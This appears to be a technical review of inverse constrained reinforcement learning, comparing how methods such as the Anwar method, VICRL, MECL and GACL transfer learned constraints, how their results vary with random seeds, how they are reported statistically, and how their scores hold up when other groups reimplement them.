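SafeQIL had a smaller spread than VICRL on two tasks and a larger one on the other two, so dropping the constrained problem didn't make results consistently more repeatable. On the goal task, SafeQIL had a lower cost but also a lower reward, 5 against 22 for VICRL. On the two car tasks, VICRL's reward collapsed.

The ablation by Papadopoulos and Vouros suggests that limiting the value of unfamiliar states helps stabilize training. When they removed the limit, the standard deviation of the cost on the goal task rose from 2.7 to 14.0, although the average cost fell from 34 to 29. These standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only three seeds.

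### The reply: less data, but weaker transfer

Yue and colleagues ask whether constraints should be built into the reward, an approach they call inverse reward correction (IRC). IRC learns a term $\Delta r$ that, when added to the known reward, makes the expert's policy optimal. In the two-player game above, $\Delta r=-c$.

They first compare how much data each approach needs. Because many corrections or costs can explain the same expert, they measure how well a learner can estimate the whole set of explanations. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, a maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and a target error $\varepsilon$, the number of samples is at most on the order of

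$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for IRC},\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for ICRL},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The quantity $\sigma$ depends on the sizes of the costs and rewards, and grows when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is about 11 at $\gamma=0.7$, the value in their grid worlds, and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. It arises because ICRL must work out which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since those are the ones it has to forbid.

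Yue and colleagues take this as confirmation that IRC needs less data, but both formulas are upper bounds, so ICRL might need far fewer samples than its bound allows. The proofs also assume a finite table of states, and that the learner can sample any action in any state and ask what the expert would do there. They involve no networks training against each other, so the result is about data and doesn't bear directly on oscillation. IRC converged in fewer iterations than ICRL in four 7-by-7 grid worlds.

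The two papers appear to conflict on transfer. Yue and colleagues use the example of a small grid with a forbidden cell on the shortest route, a reward of 10 at the goal and $\gamma=0.7$. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell makes the shortcut worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. They then raise the goal reward to 20 and add some randomness to the movement. With the same correction, the shortcut is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent takes the shortcut. A correction of −6 would have worked in both settings, but the original task doesn't require one that large. The constraint update raises a cost only while the agent visits a state too often, so it tends to stop raising the cost soon after the penalty becomes sufficient.

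A hard constraint doesn't have this weakness, because no reward can offset a violation. Yue and colleagues prove that a cost learned by ICRL still prevents entry to any region that is forbidden in both the old and the new environment. In their grid-world experiments, they raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move. Policies trained with the transferred corrections entered forbidden cells, but those trained with the ICRL costs did not.

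Hugessen and colleagues, however, write that their simplification causes no loss in transferability. They have in mind a different procedure, which uses the function learned by IRL as the cost in a new constrained problem and trains a new multiplier for the new task. In the grid example, the learned cost is 3 and the new task needs a penalty of just under 6, so a multiplier of 2 would keep the agent out. The failure that Yue and colleagues describe comes from reusing the old penalty at its old strength. Neither paper tests the alternative, which brings back the constrained problem, but only after the cost function has stopped changing, when a multiplier is easier to control.

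Removing the inner constrained problem should work best for hard constraints. Hugessen and colleagues say the learned function matches the ICRL constraint up to a scale factor, and the scale doesn't matter if the budget is zero and permitted behaviour has exactly zero cost. The scale does matter with a soft constraint. Yue and colleagues give an example in which one visit to a cell has a true cost of 1, a learned cost of 0.85 and a budget of 0.8 (ignoring discounting). Both costs rule out the visit. If the move into the cell then succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected true cost is 0.9, still over budget, but the expected learned cost is 0.765, which allows the agent to try. ICRL has this problem too, although its costs are more reliable than reward corrections when only the reward changes. In one soft-constraint grid world, the corrections became unsafe once the goal reward rose from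 1 to 1.6, while the ICRL cost was still safe at 2, the highest value tested.

The only robot test of transfer is on Half-Cheetah, with three seeds. Yue and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added a little noise to the robot's observations. The corrections no longer prevented violations, and the ICRL cost did better. However, the test used Hugessen and colleagues' basic version, with clipping and reward rescaling, instead of the improved one. If the rescaling was still active in the new environment, it would have cancelled most of the 10% increase in reward, and the failure would need another explanation, such as the noise.

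## How much do results vary with the random seed?

A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the networks' starting weights and the noise in the agent's actions. In all reinforcement learning, these choices affect which experience the agent collects first. In ICRL they also affect what the agent is trained to do later, because the next constraint update uses the policy's trajectories and changes the costs used to train the next policy.

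### How a small early difference persists

In the earlier four-route example, rewards fall from A to D, the true constraint forbids A and B, and the expert always takes C. In this version, the network stores a separate cost for each route, and each update bans the route the agent took unless the expert uses it.

With one seed, the untrained network gives every route a low cost. The agent takes A, then B, then C, and the run ends with A and B banned, which is correct. With another seed, the untrained network gives A, B and C a high cost. The agent takes D, and the update bans D and allows C. From then on the agent takes C, with A, B and D banned. Both agents now behave exactly like the expert, so neither run collects data that would change its constraint, and the legal route D stays banned only in the second run.

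Learning from fixed data removes this feedback. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) trained agents to reach goals using only recorded data. Its average variances between seeds correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate, but its tasks are too different from ICRL's for a direct comparison.

Papadopoulos and Vouros give a closer comparison. They ran the Anwar method with two groups of settings, one tuned for that method and one tuned for VICRL. They also ran plain PPO, which ignores the constraint. The table shows the average safety cost and its standard deviation over three seeds.

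| Task | Settings | Plain PPO | Anwar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | Anwar | 61 ± 8 | 63 ± 10 |
| Point robot, reach goals | VICRL | 57 ± 2 | 43 ± 35 |
| Point robot, circle inside a boundary | Anwar | 250 ± 218 | 178 ± 7 |
| Point robot, circle inside a boundary | VICRL | 409 ± 3 | 34 ± 17 |
| Car, press buttons | Anwar | 460 ± 7 | 222 ± 174 |
| Car, press buttons | VICRL | 432 ± 40 | 146 ± 24 |

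Learning a constraint increased the spread in four of the six comparisons, by a large factor in three of them. It reduced the spread in the other two, and plain PPO had the largest spread in the table. Alternation can therefore add a lot of variation, but the policy algorithm can produce as much by itself. These spreads are again rough estimates, and an agent that ignores the constraint also has an easier task.

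### What an error bar shows

ICRL papers report variation across seeds in different ways. Anwar and colleagues used five seeds for a small grid world, ten for the robot training curves, and five for the transfer tests and the ablation. Their shaded bands show the standard error. Liu and colleagues' benchmark used the same five seeds for every robot task and three of them for driving, and it reports standard deviations. Hugessen and colleagues used five seeds and report interquartile means with bootstrapped 95% intervals.

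The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, while a confidence interval describes how uncertain their average is (*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, 2026). The standard error is the standard deviation $s$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of seeds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the standard error by a value from the t-distribution to get a 95% interval. This value is 2.78 for five seeds and 4.30 for three, well above the familiar 1.96.

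To compute a bootstrapped interval from five runs, the computer draws five at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging so that a few extreme runs have less influence.

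Suppose five runs earn 0, 3,000, 3,200, 3,400 and 3,600. The same results can look quite different:

| Summary | Centre | Range shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard error | 2,640 | 1,970 to 3,310 |
| Mean, standard deviation | 2,640 | 1,150 to 4,130 |
| Mean, 95% interval from the t-distribution | 2,640 | 790 to 4,490 |
| Mean, bootstrapped 95% interval | 2,640 | 1,280 to 3,440 |
| Interquartile mean, bootstrapped 95% interval | 3,200 | 1,000 to 3,530 |

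With ten seeds, a standard-error band is less than a third as wide as a standard-deviation band, so the Anwar curves would look much steadier than the benchmark's figures even if the runs varied equally. The bootstrapped interval for the mean is also narrower than the t-interval, partly because resampling can't produce a run worse than the worst one observed.

An interquartile mean can hide the failures that matter most for safety. If four trained policies never violate the constraint and a fifth always does, the mean violation rate is 20% but the interquartile mean is zero. Hugessen and colleagues pool 25 runs, five seeds on each of five robots, and the interquartile mean drops about six runs from each end. A method that always violated the constraint on one robot and never on the others would still have an interquartile mean of zero. To guard against this, they also report the ordinary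 mean and plot each robot separately. Every method varies widely in those plots.

Variation across seeds also depends on when results are measured. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), scoring only the final checkpoint instead of averaging over the last several made the deep-learning variants' results vary more across seeds. The same applies to an ICRL run that is still oscillating.

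Hugessen and colleagues score the last 50 test episodes, which span only ten constraint updates at five episodes per update. In the $xy$ game with a step size of 0.1, ten updates cover about a sixth of a full cycle, so averaging over so few updates wouldn't remove a slow cycle.

### The benchmark's significance test

The benchmark marks a result as significantly different from VICRL's if the p-value is at most 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods really perform the same. Liu and colleagues calculated it as follows:

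1. Take the two policies that the two methods produced from one training seed.
2. Run each policy 100 times.
3. Compare the two sets of 100 results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether one policy tends to come out ahead.
4. Repeat for the other seeds and average the p-values.

The test in step 3 checks whether two particular trained policies differ, which is much easier to establish than whether two training methods differ. Suppose someone trains two policies with the same method, and one stops at the wall while the other runs through it. Over 100 episodes, the test would find an overwhelming difference between the policies, even though the same method produced both. Running more episodes would lower the p-value further but wouldn't add any training runs.

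Averaging the p-values doesn't solve this problem. If the tests are two-sided, VICRL could be clearly better with some seeds and clearly worse with others, and the average p-value would still be tiny.

The Half-Cheetah violation rates show how large the seed's effect can be. MECL's rate was 40% and VICRL's was 0%, with an average p-value of $1.52\times10^{-23}$. The usual large-sample version of the test gives exactly this value when one policy violates the constraint in all 100 episodes and the other in none. For the average to be this small, every seed included in it must have shown that same split, which seems to contradict MECL's 40% rate.

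The most likely explanation is that MECL's policy always crossed the wall with two of the five seeds and never with the other three. Every pair would then be tied for those three seeds, leaving the test no differences to rank, so the average may have left them out. If each training run is counted once, MECL would have failed in two of five runs and the other method in none of five. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.44 for that difference.

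If Liu and colleagues had applied the signed-rank test to one score per seed, no robot comparison could have been significant, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five pairs is 0.0625. With the three driving seeds, it is 0.25.

The benchmark also makes 42 comparisons with VICRL, so about two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if the methods did not differ. On Half-Cheetah, it marks BC2L's violation rate of 47% as significantly higher than VICRL's, although the average p-value of 0.079 is above the benchmark's own threshold.

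### How many seeds the Half-Cheetah gap would need

The benchmark lists feasible rewards of 3,806 ± 512 for VICRL and 3,025 ± 1,365 for MECL on Half-Cheetah. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations across five seeds, Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, gives

$$t=\frac{3806-3025}{\sqrt{512^2/5+1365^2/5}}\approx 1.2.$$

The p-value is about 0.28, compared with the benchmark's average of 0.041. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −900 to 2,450, so we can't tell from these five seeds whether VICRL is better or worse.

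A power calculation estimates how many seeds would settle the question. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, define power as the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of seeds per method is approximately

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations across seeds and $\Delta$ is the true gap. With the figures above, $n$ is about 28. Five seeds would detect a gap of this size less than a quarter of the time. To reach 80% power with five seeds, the gap would have to be at least 1,800, nearly half of VICRL's reward.

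The estimate of 28 seeds is uncertain because it relies on standard deviations estimated from five runs. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times such an estimate, so the required number of seeds could be as low as 10 or higher than 200.

It also isn't clear what the ± measures. According to the benchmark's description of its experiments, it is the standard deviation over random seeds. But the caption of the detailed table attributes the rewards to 50 runs, and the main table lists the same averages as coming from 100. If the spread were across 50 independent runs, $t$ would be 3.8, which is strong evidence of a difference. But if the runs are episodes from the same trained policy, they aren't independent evidence about the method.

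The violation rates add to the doubt about what the ± figures measure. For the robots, each ± figure is within 0.03 of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, where $p$ is the violation rate. The figures may therefore be variances, and they may describe single episodes instead of averages for each seed.

### Why five seeds can mislead

On Half-Cheetah, random seeds alone can make comparisons misleading, even when the reward is known and no constraint is being learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings except for the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so some splits are bound to look unusual, but a paper that compares two methods with five seeds each has only one split.

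In a similar example, Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms that perform equally well on Half-Cheetah. With five seeds each, they got a p-value of 0.031 and a bootstrapped interval for the gap of 259 to 1,564, which excludes zero. A test at the 5% level is expected to find a false difference in one out of 20 such comparisons, and violations of its assumptions can raise that rate.

Halving the size of the improvement to be detected quadruples the number of seeds required. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, gives an example in which the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point improvement then takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99.

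A perfect record over a few seeds is also weak evidence of reliability. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* trained each variant with 50 seeds. When all 50 succeeded, its 95% interval for a new seed's chance of success was 92.9% to 100%. By the same formula, five successes out of five give 57% to 100%, so a method that produces a safe policy with all five seeds could still fail in up to 43% of training runs.

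### How many seeds recent papers use

ICRL papers from 2025 and 2026 still use about as many seeds as Anwar and colleagues did in 2021. *ILCL* used ten seeds for its navigation tasks and five each for wiping a surface and inserting a peg. Papadopoulos and Vouros used three throughout, and Yue and colleagues used three for their Half-Cheetah transfer test.

*ILCL* ran each trained policy 1,000 times, which measures that policy precisely but has the same limitation as the benchmark's 100 episodes. Because of what it calls "adversarial instability", it keeps the constraint from the round in each run whose policy best matches the expert's actions, rather than the last one. A user could do the same without knowing the true constraint. But the reported spread then reflects both training and selection, and could be much smaller than the spread of the final rounds.

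Research on known costs has examined variation across seeds somewhat further. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence intervals narrow as seeds are added. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they chose ten. Running that many was practical because their simulator runs on graphics processors and trains up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks.

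Computing time is a manageable obstacle to running many seeds in ICRL. Liu and colleagues report two to four hours per seed for the robot tasks and ten to twelve for driving. Running two methods on Half-Cheetah with 28 seeds each would therefore take 112 to 224 hours on one machine, or about one to two days on five.

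## How much of the published gains survive reimplementation?

Running more seeds shows how repeatable a method's results are with one group's code, settings and tasks. Another group can test how much the results depend on those choices. If it reruns the original code with the original settings, a different score suggests chance or an undocumented detail. If it rebuilds the method from the paper's description and gets a low score, the method may be fragile, the description may be incomplete or the new code may have a bug. A low score on an altered task doesn't contradict the original result.

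Later ICRL papers often mix these kinds of test. The table follows the Anwar method, which most of them use as a baseline.

| Paper | Setting | Code and settings | Seeds | Result for the Anwar method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Half-Cheetah and Ant, wall at −3 | original | 10 | near-expert on both, level with the GAIL-style baseline |
| Gaurav and colleagues | same robots, wall at −1, soft constraint | original code adapted, many settings changed | 5 | constraint error of 0.41 on Ant and 0.35 on Half-Cheetah |
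| Liu and colleagues | five robot tasks, two driving tasks | the benchmark's version (MECL) | 5 for robots, 3 for driving | violation rates from 0% on Ant to 88% on Swimmer |
| Hugessen and colleagues | the same five robot tasks | the benchmark's code and settings | 5 | behind their full method on most aggregate measures |
| Hugessen and colleagues | the same five robot tasks | rebuilt with soft actor-critic (SAC) | not listed | low scores, no setting good on all five |
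| Baert and colleagues | the same five robot tasks, new expert data | constraint rate set for each task | 10 | similar to their own method on Ant, worse on the other four |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Safety-Gymnasium tasks | one group of settings tuned for this method, one for VICRL | 3 | average cost of 178 or 34 on one task, depending on the settings |

In the original paper, the Anwar method and the simpler GAIL-style baseline both reached expert-level performance on Half-Cheetah and Ant, while the binary classifier did much worse. The Anwar method beat the GAIL-style baseline only when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to other robots.

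A separate group, Baert and colleagues, found the same advantage when they repeated the transfer test with ten seeds. The Anwar method did only slightly worse than their own, and the GAIL-style baseline did far worse than both.

An "expert-level" policy also isn't always close to the best possible one. Liu and colleagues found that ICRL methods could outperform the benchmark's own expert on some of the easier tasks.

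### A rerun with different settings

Gaurav and colleagues adapted their baselines from the original repository and measured the agent's behaviour and the accuracy of the learned constraint. The table gives their averages and standard deviations over five seeds for both measures, where lower is better.

| Method | Constraint error, Ant | Constraint error, Half-Cheetah | Behaviour mismatch (NAD), Ant | Behaviour mismatch (NAD), Half-Cheetah |
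|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar method | 0.41 ± 0.00 | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 9.50 ± 2.84 | 7.50 ± 4.97 |
| GAIL-style baseline | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 8.02 ± 2.84 | 14.38 ± 2.36 |
| Gaurav method | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 6.84 ± 1.29 | 10.16 ± 7.49 |

The Anwar method learned the least accurate constraint on both robots, but on Half-Cheetah its policy behaved most like the expert. These results are compatible with the original paper, which evaluated the policies on these robots but not the learned constraints.

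The Ant error of 0.41 equals the error that a network that permits everything would get with every seed, if the scoring grid counts −1 itself as forbidden. The large spread on Half-Cheetah means that some seeds did much better than others.

Gaurav and colleagues think the Ant constraint was probably too challenging for the Anwar method. But it was only a threshold on the network's single input. The settings suggest another explanation:

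| Setting | Original, Half-Cheetah | Original, Ant | Gaurav's rerun, both robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Multiplier's starting value | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constraint learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Most constraint steps per round | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Hidden units in the constraint network | 20 | 40, 40 | 64, 64 |
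| Entropy weight | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

On Ant, the rerun used a learning rate about 17 times the original for the policy, a hundredth of the original for the multiplier, and a twentieth for the constraint network. The constraint network also took half as many steps per round, so it could move only about a fortieth as far in each round. With two or three updates per round and an excess cost of at most 1, the multiplier could rise from 0.1 to no more than about 4 over the whole run. Whether that is enough to stop an Ant depends on how the code scales its rewards.

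Gaurav and colleagues gave the methods the same learning rates and network sizes to make the comparison fair, but shared settings could still favor one method over another. For their own method, they tried two budgets on the robots and three penalty weights. They acknowledge that the Anwar method did worse than expected on two of their four small tasks and may need more tuning.

The expert data also differed from the original. The Anwar method assumes that the expert never violates the constraint, and the rerun gave the method a budget of zero. But the rerun's experts had budgets of 5 on Ant and 15 on Half-Cheetah, so their demonstrations could include violations. The method treats each violation as evidence that the far side of the wall is permitted.

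Training lengths also differed. The GAIL-style baseline trained for 3.5 million simulator steps, while the rounds listed for the Anwar method add up to 1.25 million.

Which baseline did better also depended on the task. The Anwar method had a lower constraint error than the GAIL-style baseline on the two grid worlds (0.11 against 0.31, and 0.21 against 0.25) but a higher one on the two CartPole tasks (0.21 against 0.12, and 0.27 against 0.25). The rerun shows that the method can fail badly with someone else's settings on a modified task, but not which of the changes caused the failure.

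### The benchmark's scores

For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues put the wall in Half-Cheetah and Ant back at −3. They took the learning rates for the robot tasks from the original paper and its code, but used networks with three hidden layers of 64 units for every method. The table shows the average feasible reward, with the violation rate in brackets.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
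| Half-Cheetah | 3,478 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,025 (40%) | 3,806 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,214 (0%) | 11,956 (0%) | 8,546 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 (100%) | 5.7 (58%) | 1.0 (73%) | 6.6 (39%) |
| Walker | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 142 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Driving, speed limit | −19 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Driving, distance to other cars | −17 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

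MECL's lack of violations on Ant agrees with the original paper, but its 40% violation rate on Half-Cheetah does not. The GAIL-style baseline, GACL, again kept up with the Anwar method on these two robots, earning more on Half-Cheetah without any violations and somewhat less on Ant. The binary classifier, BC2L, did much worse than the Anwar method in the original paper, but on the benchmark's Ant it earned 40% more than MECL and never crossed the wall.

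Ant is probably the easier of the two tasks. Its reward depends on distance from the starting point and it moves on a plane, so it can avoid the wall by walking sideways. Half-Cheetah moves along a line and has to learn to run in its harder direction. The lack of violations on Ant is therefore weaker evidence of a good constraint.

The benchmark's Walker scores may be poor evidence about constraint learning. No method in the benchmark averaged more than 127, whereas Baert and colleagues report 1,858 for theirs, with no violations. The benchmark's stricter measure of reward can't explain the gap, because their policy never violated the constraints. If both papers use the same reward, the benchmark's Walkers must have moved very little or fallen over early, and its ranking of methods on that task mostly reflects how well each policy learned to walk.

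The driving violation rates should also be read with caution. Baert and colleagues point out that some scenarios start with the car already breaking the constraint, so even an expert trained with the true constraint can't reach a violation rate of zero.

### A closer rerun and a failed rebuild

The comparison by Hugessen and colleagues comes closest to a pure rerun. They used the benchmark's code and settings for MECL and GACL, along with its robot tasks and expert data. Their full method earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL on all four summary statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Their basic version, without the squared penalty, separate critics or resets, also had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four. Its feasible reward was generally higher, but not always significantly.

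The advantage is less clear on individual robots. On three of the five, at least one version of their method had a confidence interval for reward that didn't overlap MECL's, with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the intervals overlapped on both measures.

They also reran the benchmark's test with faulty demonstrations, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's Half-Cheetah trajectories violate the constraint. Liu and colleagues had found that MECL coped best and that GACL was among the methods hurt most, which could suggest the multiplier makes ICRL more robust to bad data.

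GACL failed on these data in the rerun too, earning no feasible reward at any level. But the full method of Hugessen and colleagues, which also lacks a multiplier, did at least as well as MECL. GACL's failure therefore comes from something specific to GACL, and a comparison with GACL alone would have overstated the multiplier's benefit.

In the rerun, MECL's violation rate was near zero with all three sets of faulty data, which is hard to reconcile with its 40% rate on clean data in the benchmark. Faulty demonstrations should make the constraint harder to learn, so the improvement more likely comes from chance or from how the runs were scored. Hugessen and colleagues report interquartile means, which can exclude one failed run out of five but not two.

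The main doubt about their comparison with MECL is that the two methods use different policy algorithms. MECL uses PPO, which discards each batch of experience after a few updates. Their own method uses SAC, which stores old experience and keeps learning from it. The relevant combinations are:

| Policy algorithm | With a multiplier | Without a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | MECL | GACL |
| SAC | rebuild of the Anwar method | Hugessen's basic and full methods |

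The right-hand column gives a rough test of how much the policy algorithm matters. GACL and the basic SAC version earned similar rewards, with no significant difference on any of the four statistics, though the SAC version generally had fewer violations. This suggests that SAC by itself doesn't explain much of the gain in reward, although the two methods also differ in how they train the constraint network.

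The bottom row should test the multiplier, but the rebuild is too weak for a fair comparison. It had no setting that worked on all five robots. Its runs were also shorter, at 3 million steps compared with 5 million for the versions without a multiplier.

Kim and colleagues got a similar algorithm, with both SAC and a multiplier, to work, so the rebuild's low scores are not strong evidence against combining the two. Their version also alternates reinforcement learning with imitation of the expert, which the rebuild leaves out. The combination may depend on that step, or the rebuild may contain an error.

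### Why the scores change between papers

Tuning is the explanation with the most direct support. In the runs by Papadopoulos and Vouros, the Anwar method had a lower average cost with VICRL's settings than with its own on all three tasks that have both results. On the task where a point robot circles inside a boundary, the cost fell from 178 to 34. Plain PPO's cost rose under the same change, so VICRL's settings didn't make every policy safer.

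A fivefold difference in cost between two groups of settings is larger than many of the gaps between methods, though a lower cost doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. Baert and colleagues set the Anwar method's constraint rate separately for each task, which favors the baseline more than using a single rate throughout would.

The rewards also differed between papers. The standard versions of Half-Cheetah and Ant reward forward movement. Anwar and colleagues rewarded distance in any direction, because otherwise a wall behind the robot would hardly matter. The benchmark's Ant also earns a bonus for staying balanced, so an Ant that stands still collects some reward without risking a violation.

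Different rules for ending an episode also make the results harder to compare. Anwar and colleagues measured reward in a version of the task that stops at the first violation, but counted violations in a version that continues. Baert and colleagues report total reward over the whole episode and the share of steps in violation. A policy that crosses the wall after ten steps and keeps running would score poorly on Anwar and colleagues' measure of reward and very well on Baert and colleagues'.

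Changes to rewards and stopping rules can explain why the same method scores 3,000 in one paper and 6,000 in another. They explain less about how methods rank within a paper, because they all face the same task. Small changes to a task can still affect some methods more than others. When Liu and colleagues added moderate noise to the robots' movements, MECL and BC2L violated the constraint less often, apparently because the noise made them learn stricter constraints.

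Larger changes can break a method's assumptions. Anwar and colleagues stated that their maximum-entropy derivation holds only for deterministic environments. Baert and colleagues tested the effect of randomness in a grid world where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell. The Anwar method and VICRL both got worse as the moves became more random, while Baert and colleagues' own method, which models chance separately from choice, declined only slightly. This result reflects the limitation Anwar and colleagues stated and doesn't undermine their original experiments.

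Weak baselines are another likely reason for inflated gains. Each new method generally does best in the paper that introduces it. This could be because the new methods are better, or because authors put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning its competitors. Hugessen and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning only the constraint rate, but they didn't remove it, because the MECL runs used the benchmark's fixed settings.

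### VICRL and the policy mixture in other hands

In the benchmark, VICRL had the highest average reward on Half-Cheetah, Ant, Pendulum and the driving task with a distance limit. MECL scored higher than VICRL on Walker, as did GACL on Swimmer, and Liu and colleagues say no method was consistently best.

Hugessen and colleagues left out VICRL because it adds Bayesian inference, which they weren't studying. They also left out BC2L. Their comparison therefore shows an advantage over MECL and GACL, but not that their method would beat the one that did best overall in the benchmark.

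Baert and colleagues included VICRL in their comparison, using ten seeds and new expert data. On Ant, where VICRL had earned 60% more reward than MECL in the benchmark, all the methods performed similarly. On the other four robots, VICRL earned less reward than their own method and violated the constraint more often.

In the transfer test, agents trained under the constraint VICRL learned on the Ant did far worse than those trained under the one the Anwar method learned, on both the Point robot and the Ant with two disabled legs. VICRL's better benchmark scores therefore didn't mean it had learned a constraint that other robots could use.

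In a more recent comparison by Papadopoulos and Vouros, with the same settings, VICRL had a lower average cost than the Anwar method on the circling task (5 against 34) but a higher one on the goal-reaching task (63 against 43, though the Anwar method's results varied widely). VICRL also had a lower cost on the button-pressing task, where its reward had collapsed. Across these papers, VICRL's advantage over the Anwar method seems to depend on the task and the settings.

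The policy mixture has a shorter record. Gaurav and colleagues found that it had the lowest constraint error on all six tasks where the true constraint was known, and the best behaviour match on five of them. They also tested it on recorded highway traffic. For keeping a safe distance, all three methods learned a plausible gap of roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds to the car in front. For changing lanes, only the mixture method learned a constraint that made sense to the researchers, though nobody knows the true constraint on real drivers.

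Other groups have left the mixture out of their comparisons. Neither Hugessen and colleagues nor Baert and colleagues ran it as a baseline. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues doesn't include it either, even though Gaurav, Liu, Rezaee and Poupart worked on both papers. Gaurav's 2025 work on learning constraints from demonstrations covers the method again, but it comes from the same author.

The benchmark and the mixture paper share authors, so their two sets of tests of the Anwar method carry less weight than tests from two independent groups would. The mixture method's low constraint errors need confirmation more than most results here, because the baselines in that comparison ran with unfamiliar settings.

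### Has a second group confirmed any stabilizer?

To directly confirm the benefit of a stabilizer that another group introduced, a paper would need to run that group's method with and without it, using the same code and tasks. None of the papers in the first table does this. Their ablations test only their own additions, and they run other groups' methods whole.

Anwar and colleagues found that importance weights and early stopping both helped their method on Half-Cheetah. Gaurav and colleagues kept both, with the same stopping thresholds, and the method still failed on Ant. These two safeguards therefore aren't enough by themselves, though the failure might have been worse without them.

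Other groups' work supports the policy mixture only indirectly. Kim and colleagues' theory also uses every earlier policy, and later work on replay buffers keeps old trajectories for a similar reason. The only clean test of a policy mixture is still the ablation by Gaurav and colleagues on four small tasks.

PID control has been retested only with known costs, where a later group found that it reduced oscillation without consistently improving the final policy. The squared penalty that Hugessen and colleagues put on the expert's cost hasn't been retested. When Yue and colleagues tested Hugessen's method on Half-Cheetah, they used the basic version, without the penalty.

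Anwar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained competitive policies on Half-Cheetah and Ant without a multiplier, using PPO, and Hugessen and colleagues did the same with SAC. These results suggest that the multiplier is unnecessary for good behaviour on the robot that supplied the data, but they don't show that training is steadier without it. The GAIL-style baseline did badly in both transfer tests, and the full method of Hugessen and colleagues wasn't tested this way in these comparisons.
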